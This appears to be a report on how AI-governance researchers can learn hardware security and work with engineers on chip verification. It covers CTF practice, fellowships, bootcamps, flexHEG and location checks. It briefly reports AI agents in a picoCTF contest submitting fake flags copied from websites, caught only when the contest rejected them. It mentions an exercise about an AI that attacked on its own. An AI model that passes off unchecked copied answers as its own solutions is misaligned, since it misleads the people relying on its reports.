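Debono (2026) notes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the CTF community expects people who write challenges to know the solution. Players therefore know that a weakness exists and that somebody can find it in the time allowed, so a player who finds nothing should keep looking. By contrast, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a verification proposal can't tell whether the design is sound or the reviewer missed something. The reviewer may also have no device to test, because they have to judge the proposal before anyone builds it.

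Puzzles are also narrow in scope. The player attacks one program or cipher in a few hours, whereas a state has years, a large budget and every branch of the attack tree to choose from. CTF practice may even draw attention away from the non-technical branches and towards clever technical attacks.

CTF puzzles also leave out politics, so a player never has to ask whether both governments would accept a sensor, or what to do about an ambiguous reading that might start a crisis. Some policy contests do give practice with such questions. The Sanford School of Public Policy's *Sanford Cyber Cup Students Confront an AI That Attacked on Its Own* describes an October 2026 exercise in which about 50 Duke University students had to advise a simulated National Security Council on a cyber crisis, with incomplete evidence and a recommendation due within the hour. That exercise had no flag to find, so a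 governance researcher would probably benefit from both kinds of practice, since each covers what the other leaves out.

### What AI has done to the scoreboard

AI systems now solve most ordinary CTF puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on puzzles the researchers had earlier given to people. Those participants had up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and even the ones with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code, using models available in April 2026, solved every puzzle in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

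Expert-level security tasks were still difficult for AI models in the spring. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on 95 narrow security tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest with 958 active human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that the AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the best 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32. In the company's 2026 benchmark contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used an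 agent, and 15 teams solved every puzzle, compared with two in 2024 (Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026)). The puzzles and entrants also changed over those years, so the increase can't all be credited to AI.

picoCTF's records show the sharpest break. Kearns and colleagues report that the median hard puzzle went unsolved for about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025, and for five minutes in 2026. All of the top 50 teams solved everything in 2026, so only speed separated them. The platform can't see which tools players use, but the researchers considered easier puzzles, leaked answers and stronger entrants as explanations and found that none of them fitted the data.

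This makes a recent CTF record weak evidence of individual skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a post by a player whose team ranked in the world's top ten until the end of 2025, argues that open online contests now reward whoever can afford to run the most agents, and that recruiting by CTF results is becoming less meaningful. AI governance employers are especially likely to trust a ranking without checking it, because they may have no security staff to interview candidates. Results from before 2023 are more reliable, as are results from supervised events where the organisers ban AI. A simpler test is to ask the candidate to explain why the attack worked in one puzzle and suggest a change that would have stopped it.

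Contest organisers are trying to restore some meaning to the scores. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes a contest with separate scoreboards for teams that use AI and teams that don't. Xi and colleagues gave points for a flag only if the team submitted logs showing how it or its agent had reached the answer.

Practising by hand is still worthwhile for policy researchers, because they want to understand weaknesses, not rank highly. There is some evidence that AI tools hinder learning. Among picoCTF players who returned for another contest, 84% improved their position relative to the field before AI tools became widespread, and 41% did so afterwards. The comparison is weak because the earlier group had only 800 players, all of whom returned in 2022, when an expanded beginner track had changed the contest. A player can also improve and still lose position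 if other players improve more.

In the same contest, some players let agents submit answers unchecked, and the agents copied fake flags from websites that claimed to have the solutions. The players found out because the contest rejected the answers. A researcher who asks an AI system to review a verification proposal has no such check. If the system describes a flaw that doesn't exist, or misses one that does, the researcher has to notice, and that takes the kind of understanding that comes from working through some failures unaided. Spending 10 or 20 hours on beginner puzzles without AI, then reading the write-ups, seems sensible alongside the cryptography reading.

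## Which fellowships, bootcamps and workshops join security with AI policy?

People who teach themselves from textbooks and puzzles can keep misjudging whole systems because nobody corrects them. Fellowships, bootcamps (short, intensive courses) and workshops put them in contact with people who can. Most of these programmes advertise "AI security", which can mean protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, using AI to attack or defend ordinary networks, or verifying what other people do with their AI chips. Anyone who wants to learn about verification has to check how much of the syllabus covers it.

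### Research and training

The MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks and takes place mainly in Berkeley, California. The latest session runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and some fellows then stay for an extension. In the systems security track, fellows work with mentors on the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on. One group looks for information that leaks into or out of AI chips, network switches, power supplies and chillers. Such leaks could give inspectors evidence or let thieves smuggle out secrets. Another group works with the SL5 Task Force, which plans to build a prototype data centre with AI companies, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

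Each project should produce something others can examine, such as a security audit, a prototype defence, a demonstrated attack or a proposal for a verification protocol. The intended readers include policy staff who need technical groundwork to enforce compute rules and export controls.

How much security experience applicants need depends on the mentor. At MATS, Keri Warr, an Anthropic security engineer, asks for at least some experience in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and preferably depth in two of them. Mauricio Baker, lead author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, runs a group on checking compliance with such agreements. He asks for analytical and writing skills, good research judgement, fast learning and knowledge of the AI landscape. A policy researcher could plausibly meet those requirements.

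MATS also has a policy and governance track in the same session. Applicants send one general application, choose their tracks, then take an evaluation for each track and apply to individual mentors. A policy researcher could therefore apply to both Baker's group and the policy track, but would still have to take the security track's evaluation.

The first AI Security Bootcamp taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers over four weeks in London in August 2025 (*Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, 2025). Participants needed a good grounding in deep learning and had to be comfortable with Python, but could be fairly new to security. The course covered cryptography and networks, then the security of AI chips and their supply chains, then attacks on machine-learning systems. In the last week, each participant worked with a mentor on a project, such as building a defence or recreating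 a known cyberattack in a controlled setting.

The second bootcamp, in Singapore in April 2026, lasted seven days and had places for 10 to 12 people. This time the organisers wanted security professionals with five or more years of hands-on experience, and sent them preparatory work on AI, though *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* also encouraged anyone with a strong background in one of the course's areas to apply. Participants covered threat modelling and attacks on models in the early days, confidential computing on the fourth day, verification on the fifth and data-centre security on the sixth. The last day covered hardware governance, including protection against treaty violations, and AI control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI system could do.

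The best match for a governance researcher is probably AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, a free course that lasts two to six weeks and requires no background in security. The organisers want participants to be able to evaluate proposed security designs, including those that use hardware attestation, and to judge whether a defence would work against a sophisticated attacker. Researchers need these skills to question a verification proposal.

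Each day covers a weakness and a defence against it, usually with a historical failure as an example. The second day covers remote attestation, a defence against the risk that a compromised machine can report that nothing is wrong. Its example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. After an hour of lecture and discussion, participants spend about seven hours in pairs building the defence. The other four days of the first week cover threat modelling, confidential computing on AI chips, side channels and supply chains. The second week is mostly about protecting company networks and matters less for verification.

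Two things might keep policy researchers away. Most participants can already write code, understand basic networking or use a command line, so a lawyer might struggle in the laboratory sessions. The organisers take expressions of interest for a future course but list no date.

### Jobs in government

Other programmes put technical people into policy jobs, such as TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices for a limited period. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people, and six of their biographies mention work or expertise in security. Only Daniel Reichert's biography mentions cryptography. He was a cryptography architect at LinkedIn before joining the office of Senator Ron Wyden. Indri Adisoemarta, who had modelled chip manufacturing at Intel, joined Representative Doris Matsui's office. None of the biographies mentions verification of AI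 activity, although Alexander Koch, an engineer who went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, lists export controls and AI governance among his interests.

In 2024, TechCongress' separate *AI Security Fellowship* offered a year in a federal agency, such as the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, to technologists with at least seven years of work or postgraduate study. Fellows were to help carry out the 2023 executive order on AI, with tasks such as auditing, red-teaming and threat assessments. Applications have closed.

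The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a larger programme in Washington. The Rutgers careers office, which advertised it, says Horizon pays fellows to work full-time for one or two years in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, and trains them in policy. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that junior fellows can go only to think tanks, and that a new senior level is typically for people with at least 12 years of experience.

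In mid-2026, Horizon also opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who can start work in a federal office almost immediately. Ogar (2026) describes the terms in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, while senior fellows typically have 10 to 15 or more years and earn at least $250,000. Applicants must be US citizens. Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance (government permission to see classified information), but expects some jobs not to need one. It accepts self-taught expertise.

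The fellowship responds to a shortage of AI staff in government. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that some agencies with important new duties have at most a handful of full-time AI staff, so one more expert can considerably extend what an office can do. But little of this work involves verification. The duties come from an executive order and a presidential memorandum that mainly concern cybersecurity, tests of AI models and domestic infrastructure. Neither document gives a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers chip export controls. The State Department, which would probably help negotiate a treaty, has one formal task, a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. A security engineer who joins through the fellowship is therefore more likely to defend networks or test models than to assess a proposal for checking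 chips.

### One-day meetings

The AI Security Forum, which runs the free bootcamp, also holds conferences. The AI Security Forum (2025) took place in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON, for about 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers. Its schedule had two one-hour sessions on hardware-enabled verification. In one, Baker outlined the field's open problems, took questions and discussed how people could get involved. In the other, Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British government research funder, had small groups compare on-chip, off-chip and software-only designs from the viewpoints of developers, auditors and users. A policy researcher could use these sessions to meet people who could review a draft, but two hours is too short to learn how to review one.

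The AViD workshop of May 2026 was entirely about verification. FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held it alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic security conference. More than 100 people attended. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists AI policy among the expertise the organisers wanted, along with machine learning, cryptography, systems and hardware security. The 11 listed speakers included the cryptographer Ari Juels and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Break-out discussions and a poster session let participants compare the assumptions behind different proposals.

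The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so an engineer could admit a design's weakness without being publicly named. The organisers have since put the talks on YouTube.

*AViD Workshop 2026* also lists ways to continue the work, including quick research grants, a week-long hackathon in Cambridge and an incubator for new organisations. Most of these suit people who build things, but policy writers could enter one of them, a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on topics including AI verification. Winners receive $10,000, publication, and help finding money and a team to carry out the idea.

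### Who teaches what to whom

The table compares what participants bring to each programme with what they gain from it. The last column gives the outcome figures from the organisers' own descriptions.

| Programme | What participants bring | What the programme adds | Length | Outcome figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS systems security track | Depth in security, hardware or systems | A supervised project on protecting or checking AI infrastructure | 10 weeks | None |
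| AI Security Bootcamp, London | Machine learning and programming | Security basics and a project | 4 weeks | None |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | Several years in security | AI systems, their weaknesses and some hardware governance | 7 days | None |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | Usually some computing, but no security | Threat modelling, attestation and other defences | 2 to 6 weeks | None |
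| TechCongress AI Security Fellowship | At least seven years in technology | A job in a federal agency | 1 year | None |
| Horizon Fellowship | Expertise in a subject such as AI or biotechnology | Policy training and a job in Washington | 1 to 2 years | Over 80 fellows placed since 2022 |
| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas | A mixture of technical and policy experience | Talks, workshops and contacts | 1 day | Attendance only |
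| AViD workshop | Mostly technical expertise | Talks, discussions and contacts | 1 day | Attendance only |

These programmes rarely teach security to policy people, and most of them do not teach AI to security people either. The Singapore bootcamp clearly does teach AI to security people, and the MATS track does so to some extent, since it prefers machine learning experience but does not require it. The London bootcamp and the AI Security Forum's course teach security to people from outside the field. TechCongress and Horizon teach people who already have technical or other expertise how government works.

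None of these programmes recruits mainly policy researchers and teaches them security. The London course required knowledge of machine learning. The AI Security Forum's course could teach policy researchers, but its organisers expect most participants to have some computing skills.

Programmes and cohorts announced since the summer of 2026 do not combine security teaching with AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), published in October, introduces fellows who will work on how the government evaluates advanced models, on biosecurity and on training a workforce for AI safety. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the same month, describes research that fellows from various disciplines did under expert supervision. A fellow in either programme could choose a verification topic, but would have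 to learn security elsewhere.

Training for security specialists is growing faster. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation chose 14 colleges and universities in July for programmes that combine AI and cybersecurity. Students who accept a scholarship must then work in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. They will learn to detect attacks with AI and to build AI systems that resist attacks. As a result, governments may have more people in a few years who could learn verification quickly. The University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* is an eight-week summer programme for researchers from universities, industry and government. It emphasises adversarial robustness, or how well AI models withstand inputs designed to make them fail.

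### What happened to the participants

In a job advert reproduced in MisuJob's *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon reports that more than 80 fellows have taken full-time posts since 2022, mostly on AI and biotechnology policy, and that it is training and placing another 35 in 2026. It claims a 100% placement rate and says a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service.

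These figures show that Horizon is good at getting people into policy jobs. They don't show how much the fellowship contributed, because Horizon selects capable people who want such jobs, and some would have found them anyway. They also don't cover how many fellows had a security background, or whether any of them changed a decision about a technical proposal. The Rapid Response Fellowship is too new to judge by its alumni.

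There is a little evidence of what research in the MATS track leads to. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp, whom *AViD Workshop 2026* lists under MATS, discussed early work on classifying what AI chips are doing from their power use without leaking secrets. This shows that the research reaches other specialists, but not whether it reaches officials. The track's description covers where strong candidates came from and what they are supposed to produce, but not where they went afterwards.

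The bootcamps report even less. The call for the Singapore course mentions the earlier one in London but gives no results from it, such as how many participants moved into security work. AViD's organisers listed grants, jobs and an incubator after the workshop, but the list doesn't show how many attendees used them.

Bootcamps could easily measure participants' ability to question a proposal. Organisers could give each participant a short verification proposal with several known flaws on the first day, and a different one of similar difficulty on the last day. Engineers who don't know which answers came first could then mark them. With 12 participants the result would be rough, but it would be more informative than a list of alumni's employers.

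### A division of labour or a gap?

There is a good case for leaving security to specialists, because it takes years to become competent at attacking hardware and few policy researchers have that time. Teaching AI to security professionals may also be quicker than teaching security to AI researchers. The AI Security Bootcamp for security professionals in Singapore lasted seven days, while the one for AI researchers in London lasted four weeks. The comparison is loose, because the Singapore participants also did preparatory work and the London ones did a project. Still, if a programme has only a dozen places, its organisers can reasonably prefer people who could soon build or break a real mechanism.

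Governance organisations can also hire or consult experts, and an office with a good engineer may not need its lawyers to understand attestation.

This arrangement works only if somebody notices when to ask the engineer. A think-tank researcher who misreads an attestation report has no reason to ask for a review. Experts in federal agencies and congressional offices may catch the mistake, but by then the proposal may have shaped what officials consider possible. An engineer used to commercial security may also overlook collusion by a state, unless a policy colleague knows enough about hardware to raise it.

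These programs also center on the United States. Horizon and TechCongress place fellows in the US government or Washington think tanks, and the Rapid Response Fellowship accepts only US citizens. A treaty would need competent people in other governments too, and those governments would want their own advisers.

The division of labour makes sense for officials and staff who mainly explain proposals to others, but researchers who write or compare verification proposals lack some necessary training. The first week of the AI Security Forum's course already covers most of what they need. An organiser could replace some of the programming with exercises on published proposals, and have a security engineer and an arms-control specialist mark the answers. A one-week course for a dozen people would probably cost less than the salary of one Rapid Response fellow.

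Until such a course exists, policy researchers who are comfortable with code could register their interest in the AI Security Forum's bootcamp or apply to Baker's group at MATS. Those who aren't could follow the staged reading, watch the AViD talks, and use a one-day meeting to find an engineer willing to criticise a draft. Bringing a page or two of the draft helps, because in ten minutes an engineer can say much more about a specific claim than about verification in general.

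## How do hardware security engineers and governance researchers design chip mechanisms together?

Designing a mechanism together takes much longer than having an engineer correct a claim in a draft, which can take ten minutes, because each side keeps changing the other's task. Governance researchers decide which claim the mechanism should support and who has to believe it. Engineers say what they could build to support the claim and how someone would attack it. Their answer often shows that the claim was too broad, so the researchers must decide whether a narrower one still serves the rule.

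Checking a chip's location is a good example. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so an official may want to know whether a chip sold to a permitted country is still there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and eight co-authors, describes a way to find out. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further.

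An engineer would object to the 200-kilometre figure because signals travel through space at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip on a satellite link could therefore be almost 1,500 kilometres away and still reply in time. The method supports the claim that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, but not the stronger claim that it is in Malaysia.

Governance researchers then have to decide what a regulator should do when the circle of possible locations reaches into a prohibited country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the chip is in that country whenever the measurements can't rule it out. But an honest data centre near the border would then fail the check, and an engineer can't say how many such failures an ally would tolerate. The method also conflicts with efforts to protect model weights. Many leading AI developers want to disconnect their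 data centres from the internet to keep the weights safe, and a disconnected chip can't reply. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to reconcile the two goals.

Governance researchers also correct engineers, mostly by reminding them that in verification the chip's owner is a possible attacker. The blog struct (2024) compared two early policy proposals with digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought. DRM designers also treat the device's owner as the adversary, so they have relevant experience. But a state might gain a military advantage by breaking a treaty mechanism, so it can spend far more on an attack than someone who wants to copy a film.

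### The workshop of August 2024

The policy proposals came first. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that governments could help to control through operating licences. Each chip would depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically (CNAS, 2024). A 2024 RAND working paper led by Kulp also proposed licences, as well as a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group.

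RAND also held an expert workshop on hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2024. It is hard to trace what the experts contributed, because O'Gara and colleagues credit the working paper for the licences and the fixed set and do not cite the workshop.

In August 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Ten participants wrote the resulting paper. Six are academics in hardware security and related engineering fields, at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. The others include O'Gara, who was studying AI governance at Oxford, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute. Kulp belongs to both groups, as a policy fellow at RAND and a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The acknowledgements list ten more participants, including Tim Fist and Caleb Withers,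 who wrote the CNAS plan with a third author, so at least some of the people who had drafted the proposals were present for the criticism.

The paper covers technical feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions for each of four mechanisms: reports on training and inference, checks on how chips are connected, location checks, and licences.

The fixed set shows what engineering knowledge adds to a policy idea, in this case that a developer who can't connect enough chips can't train a very large model. Chips in big clusters break fairly often. If a group accepts no new members, each failure shrinks it permanently, but a procedure for admitting replacements also gives an attacker a way in. Groups could also divide a training run between them and exchange only averaged results, so an attacker might need to compromise just one device in each group to act as a bridge. With 10,000 chips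 in groups of 100, that means 100 devices instead of 10,000. A policy paper that multiplied the cost of compromising one chip by the number of chips would then overestimate the cost of cheating by a factor of 100.

Licences also depend on parts that few policy readers would think of. If a licence allows a chip to perform a set number of operations, the chip has to count them and remember the count after it is switched off. AI chips already have performance counters, but users can reset them. The usual kind of permanent memory is slow to write and wears out if updated too often, so it can't record every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could save its count once an hour and keep a small store of electricity to save the latest value if the power fails. Someone then has to show that an attacker can't interfere with the save during a power failure.

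Advocates often cite existing products. The announcement *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the example of iPhone hardware, which is designed to stop users from running apps from outside Apple's store. CNAS mentioned commercial hardware licences. O'Gara and colleagues name one, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features when the customer pays, but they ask how well existing protections would suit governance. Using those protections to enforce AI rules would make them a much more valuable target for attackers. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

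The engineers also have to consider false alarms. An enclosure could disable a chip when it detects tampering. If each enclosure did this by mistake once every ten years on average, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 working chips a day. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that companies will adopt such mechanisms only if false alerts are rare and the mechanisms disrupt operations little.

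The paper leaves some decisions to the policy side, such as who should issue licences, which it calls "primarily a policy question". But engineers could design a system that requires several parties to issue a licence together, which would make it harder for one government to switch off another's chips.

The paper lists 24 sets of open questions but does not say which participant raised which. The engineers probably supplied the ones about replacing broken chips, securing memory and protecting the timing servers, but this is a guess based on the subject matter. The paper also does not show whether the CNAS or RAND proposals changed afterwards. It favors mechanisms that operators can add to existing chips, because a new chip design could take several years to reach production.

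### flexHEG, from memo to technical report

In the same month, a group with a similar idea proposed a more ambitious mechanism, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *Memo* (2024) that introduced it required that nobody have a viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering. It also required that governments be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

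The design had four layers. A secure processor would decide whether a computation complied with the rules. Sensors and data connections would supply the processor with information, a tamper detector would disable the chip if someone interfered with it, and an independent power source would keep the protection running during shipping and power cuts. The components ranged from 2 to 6 on a technology readiness scale of 1 to 9, and the group aimed for at least 7. It hoped to demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

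Later that August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Interim Report*. Onni Aarne, who had also led the CNAS plan, worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and the two other co-authors worked at ARIA, the British research funder. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, and *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is its technical part. By then the four layers had become two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

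The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against a rule. If the rule limits the number of operations in a training run, the processor signs a certificate that the run stayed within the limit, which the developer can show to an inspector without revealing the model. The processor could also repeat a little of the AI chip's work to check it. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, so repeating the work of one would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. The enclosure prevents anyone from opening the device to alter the processor or steal its keys, or at least makes an attempt evident.

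Petrie and Aarne turned these aims into 25 requirements, including ones for timekeeping, cooling, reliability and compatibility with standard racks. They also compared four ways to add flexHEG to AI chips.

| Route | Help needed from chip makers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | Extensive | Takes years and cannot protect chips already sold |
| Add separate parts to existing machines | Less | An attacker may find it easier to separate the parts from the chip |
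| Change the firmware, the low-level code inside the components | The component's maker has to sign the new code | Some physical attacks can get past the check on the signature |
| Run checking software in a trusted execution environment | Little, where the chip supports it | Can show what ran, but can't stop the owner from running something else |

Building flexHEG into the chip would give the best security, but it would take too long. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI work. Even if makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the replacement would have finished between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. The report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built before 2030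 may still be in use for AI development afterwards. Parts that can be added later therefore became much more attractive.

Speed also limited where the guarantee processor could go. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. The interlock would encrypt the data, which takes roughly 75 operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes a second with its memory, so encrypting all of it would take 225 trillion operations a second, or about 11% of the chip's capacity of 1,980 trillion. The figure falls to about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. Dedicated circuits could reduce these figures. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily accept flexHEG if it raised costs by 1% to 2%, and might accept up to 20%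 if it had strong political support.

One promising place for the interlock is the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Data centre operators can replace this part, and Amazon already uses its own version in some Nvidia racks. But data that moves only between a chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips over fast links, would not pass through the controller, so the interlock would need another way to read it.

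Heat limits how engineers can design the enclosure. One of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts, as much as a small electric heater. A sealed box would trap that heat, and holes for air or cooling liquid would give an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne consider passing air through a metal foam that blocks any direct line into the box, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transferring its heat out through the wall.

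The box could hold a single chip or a whole rack. A larger box is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but nobody should open it for repairs. If 5% of chips fail in a year, a box of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁸), and a rack of 72 would have a 98% chance. Designers could add spare chips, but this works better for some ways of connecting chips than for others.

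These constraints changed the proposal in ways that matter for a treaty. In 2024 the aim was a mechanism that nobody could viably bypass. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They also separated two uses that the *Memo* had treated together. To verify what a developer has already done, the enclosure only has to ensure that tampering with many devices would be noticed. If the developer is making a promise about the future, the enclosure also has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, because otherwise the developer could break the seal later and keep using the chip.

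Later work also reconsidered human inspections. The *Memo* presented flexHEG as a way to avoid both inspections and chip registries. Petrie and Aarne discuss seals and round-the-clock cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material, and note that tamper-evident enclosures suit situations where somebody can inspect the chips. A negotiator who had read only the *Memo* might have left inspection rights out of a draft treaty, and they would be hard to add later.

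The documents do not show who caused these changes. Petrie attended the August 2024 workshop and co-wrote its paper, so he would have heard the engineers' objections, but the ideas could also have come from the published research that he and Aarne cite. The prototype mentioned in the 2025 report measures a chip's power use, which is only one possible source of data. The report listed the enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor and automated checking among the remaining projects.

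### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Engineering firms have since begun to build parts of a verification system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps and a method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo wrote the post after AI company employees called in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development.

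The taps record the traffic, and the verifier later reruns a sample of the declared work. Even reruns of honestly declared work don't always match exactly, so DiFR measures how far an output differs from a trusted rerun. This helps the verifier tell whether the difference comes from ordinary rounding or a different model.

Most earlier research on recomputation treats the tap, the network and the checking software separately. On a real rack, the engineers have to make them work together, which means capturing the data without losing any, matching each piece of traffic to a job, and protecting the operator's secrets. Amodo is also working on power analysis, the design of the taps, and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Without a wipe, a chip could hold a hidden model or unfinished work while appearing to do its declared job.

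The firm writes that it needs "guidance from companies and governments on which claims are highest priority". Some of its tools could support several rules, while others serve only one. It gives three examples of claims, and they would lead to quite different equipment:

- **A data centre does only inference.** The verifier has to account for everything the chips do, so it would need reliable taps and probably power meters and memory wipes too.
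- **A company is running a particular model that has passed certain tests.** Rerunning a sample of requests on the approved model fits this claim well, as long as the log of requests is complete.
- **Training follows an agreed program and dataset.** The verifier would have to rerun parts of the training, which requires access to data and partly trained models that companies guard closely.

If governments care most about the third claim, a system built to check the second won't give them what they need, however well it works. They may still prefer the second because it is easier to check and reveals less. Choosing between them requires both an engineer's estimate of how hard each is to check and a policy judgement about which violation would do the most harm.

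Amodo's post gives no results from the pilot, so there is no evidence yet that the pilot has taught policy researchers anything or changed a proposal. The most useful results would be the share of traffic the taps miss, the rate of false alarms on honest work, and the extra cost per rack, because governance researchers could put those figures directly into proposals. The firm also has an interest in presenting the technology as feasible. The same post describes Lucid Computing's testbed, which has a separate team of attackers who publish negative findings too.

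### What makes joint work difficult

Chip companies keep their designs secret, which affects all these projects. None of the workshop paper's ten authors listed a chip maker as an affiliation. O'Gara and colleagues write that protections against tampering may be difficult to test on AI chips without the designers' cooperation. They suggest starting with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. These let researchers test a protection's logic but would probably not reproduce the heat and packaging of a large AI chip.

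Petrie and Aarne ran into the same obstacle. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, so their estimate of one to four years is rough. Secrecy has also influenced the architecture. One advantage of the interlock is that its designers can treat the AI chip as a closed box and need less information from its maker.

Makers of secure enclosures are secretive too. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic devices. IBM and Private Machines sell them, and neither publishes much about how its products resist tampering. A researcher could learn more by signing a confidentiality agreement, but a treaty mechanism needs evidence that both sides can examine, and a rival government would have only the researcher's word.

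The two professions also expect different kinds of answers. A minister may want to know whether a chip is tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues define the word relative to the attackers who matter, so the same device could be tamper-proof if the concern is a small firm and only tamper-resistant if it is a state. An engineer would rather give the cost of an attack, which requires two figures, the cost of the first success and the cost of repeating it. If the first break costs $10 million and each further chip costs $100, a state could defeat 10,000 chips for about $11 million. If each further chip costs $100,000, the total would be about $1 billion. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate for state attackers, so negotiators lack a reliable estimate of the figure most useful to them.

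Academic career incentives may discourage engineers from doing this work, though the evidence is indirect. Hardware security researchers can publish new attacks on existing devices, but they can't attack a treaty mechanism that nobody has built, and a paper about one will consist largely of questions. The workshop paper appeared as a ten-minute talk at a workshop on technical AI governance in July 2025, almost a year after the meeting. That probably counts for less in an engineering department than a paper at a leading security conference. Dedicated funding, such as the round for hardware-enabled mechanisms, could partly make up for this.

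Hardware security researchers have shown interest in policy before, and they already knew that a sound design is not enough if nobody has a reason to adopt it. CRA's *CCC Releases Mechanism Design for Improving Hardware Security Workshop Report* (2023) describes a meeting on how to give users, chip designers and the firms that assemble systems a reason to maintain security. Simha Sethumadhavan, one of the meeting's leaders, also attended the August 2024 workshop.

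Timing may be the easiest problem to fix. By August 2024, the licences and the fixed set were already in published proposals, so the engineers at the workshop were examining other people's designs. The flexHEG group set its two requirements before inviting teams to send one or two pages on how they would build the components. An engineer who joins at that stage can say a requirement is too strict, but the researchers may already have promised it to officials. Amodo has the opposite problem, since it is building equipment before any government has chosen a claim.

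A governance researcher could avoid both problems by bringing an engineer a claim to support, without proposing a mechanism. For the fixed set, the claim might be "no group of more than N chips trained a model together". The engineer could then compare ways to support it, and point out early that chips break and someone has to replace them.

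## How can a governance organisation get its proposals attacked by outsiders?

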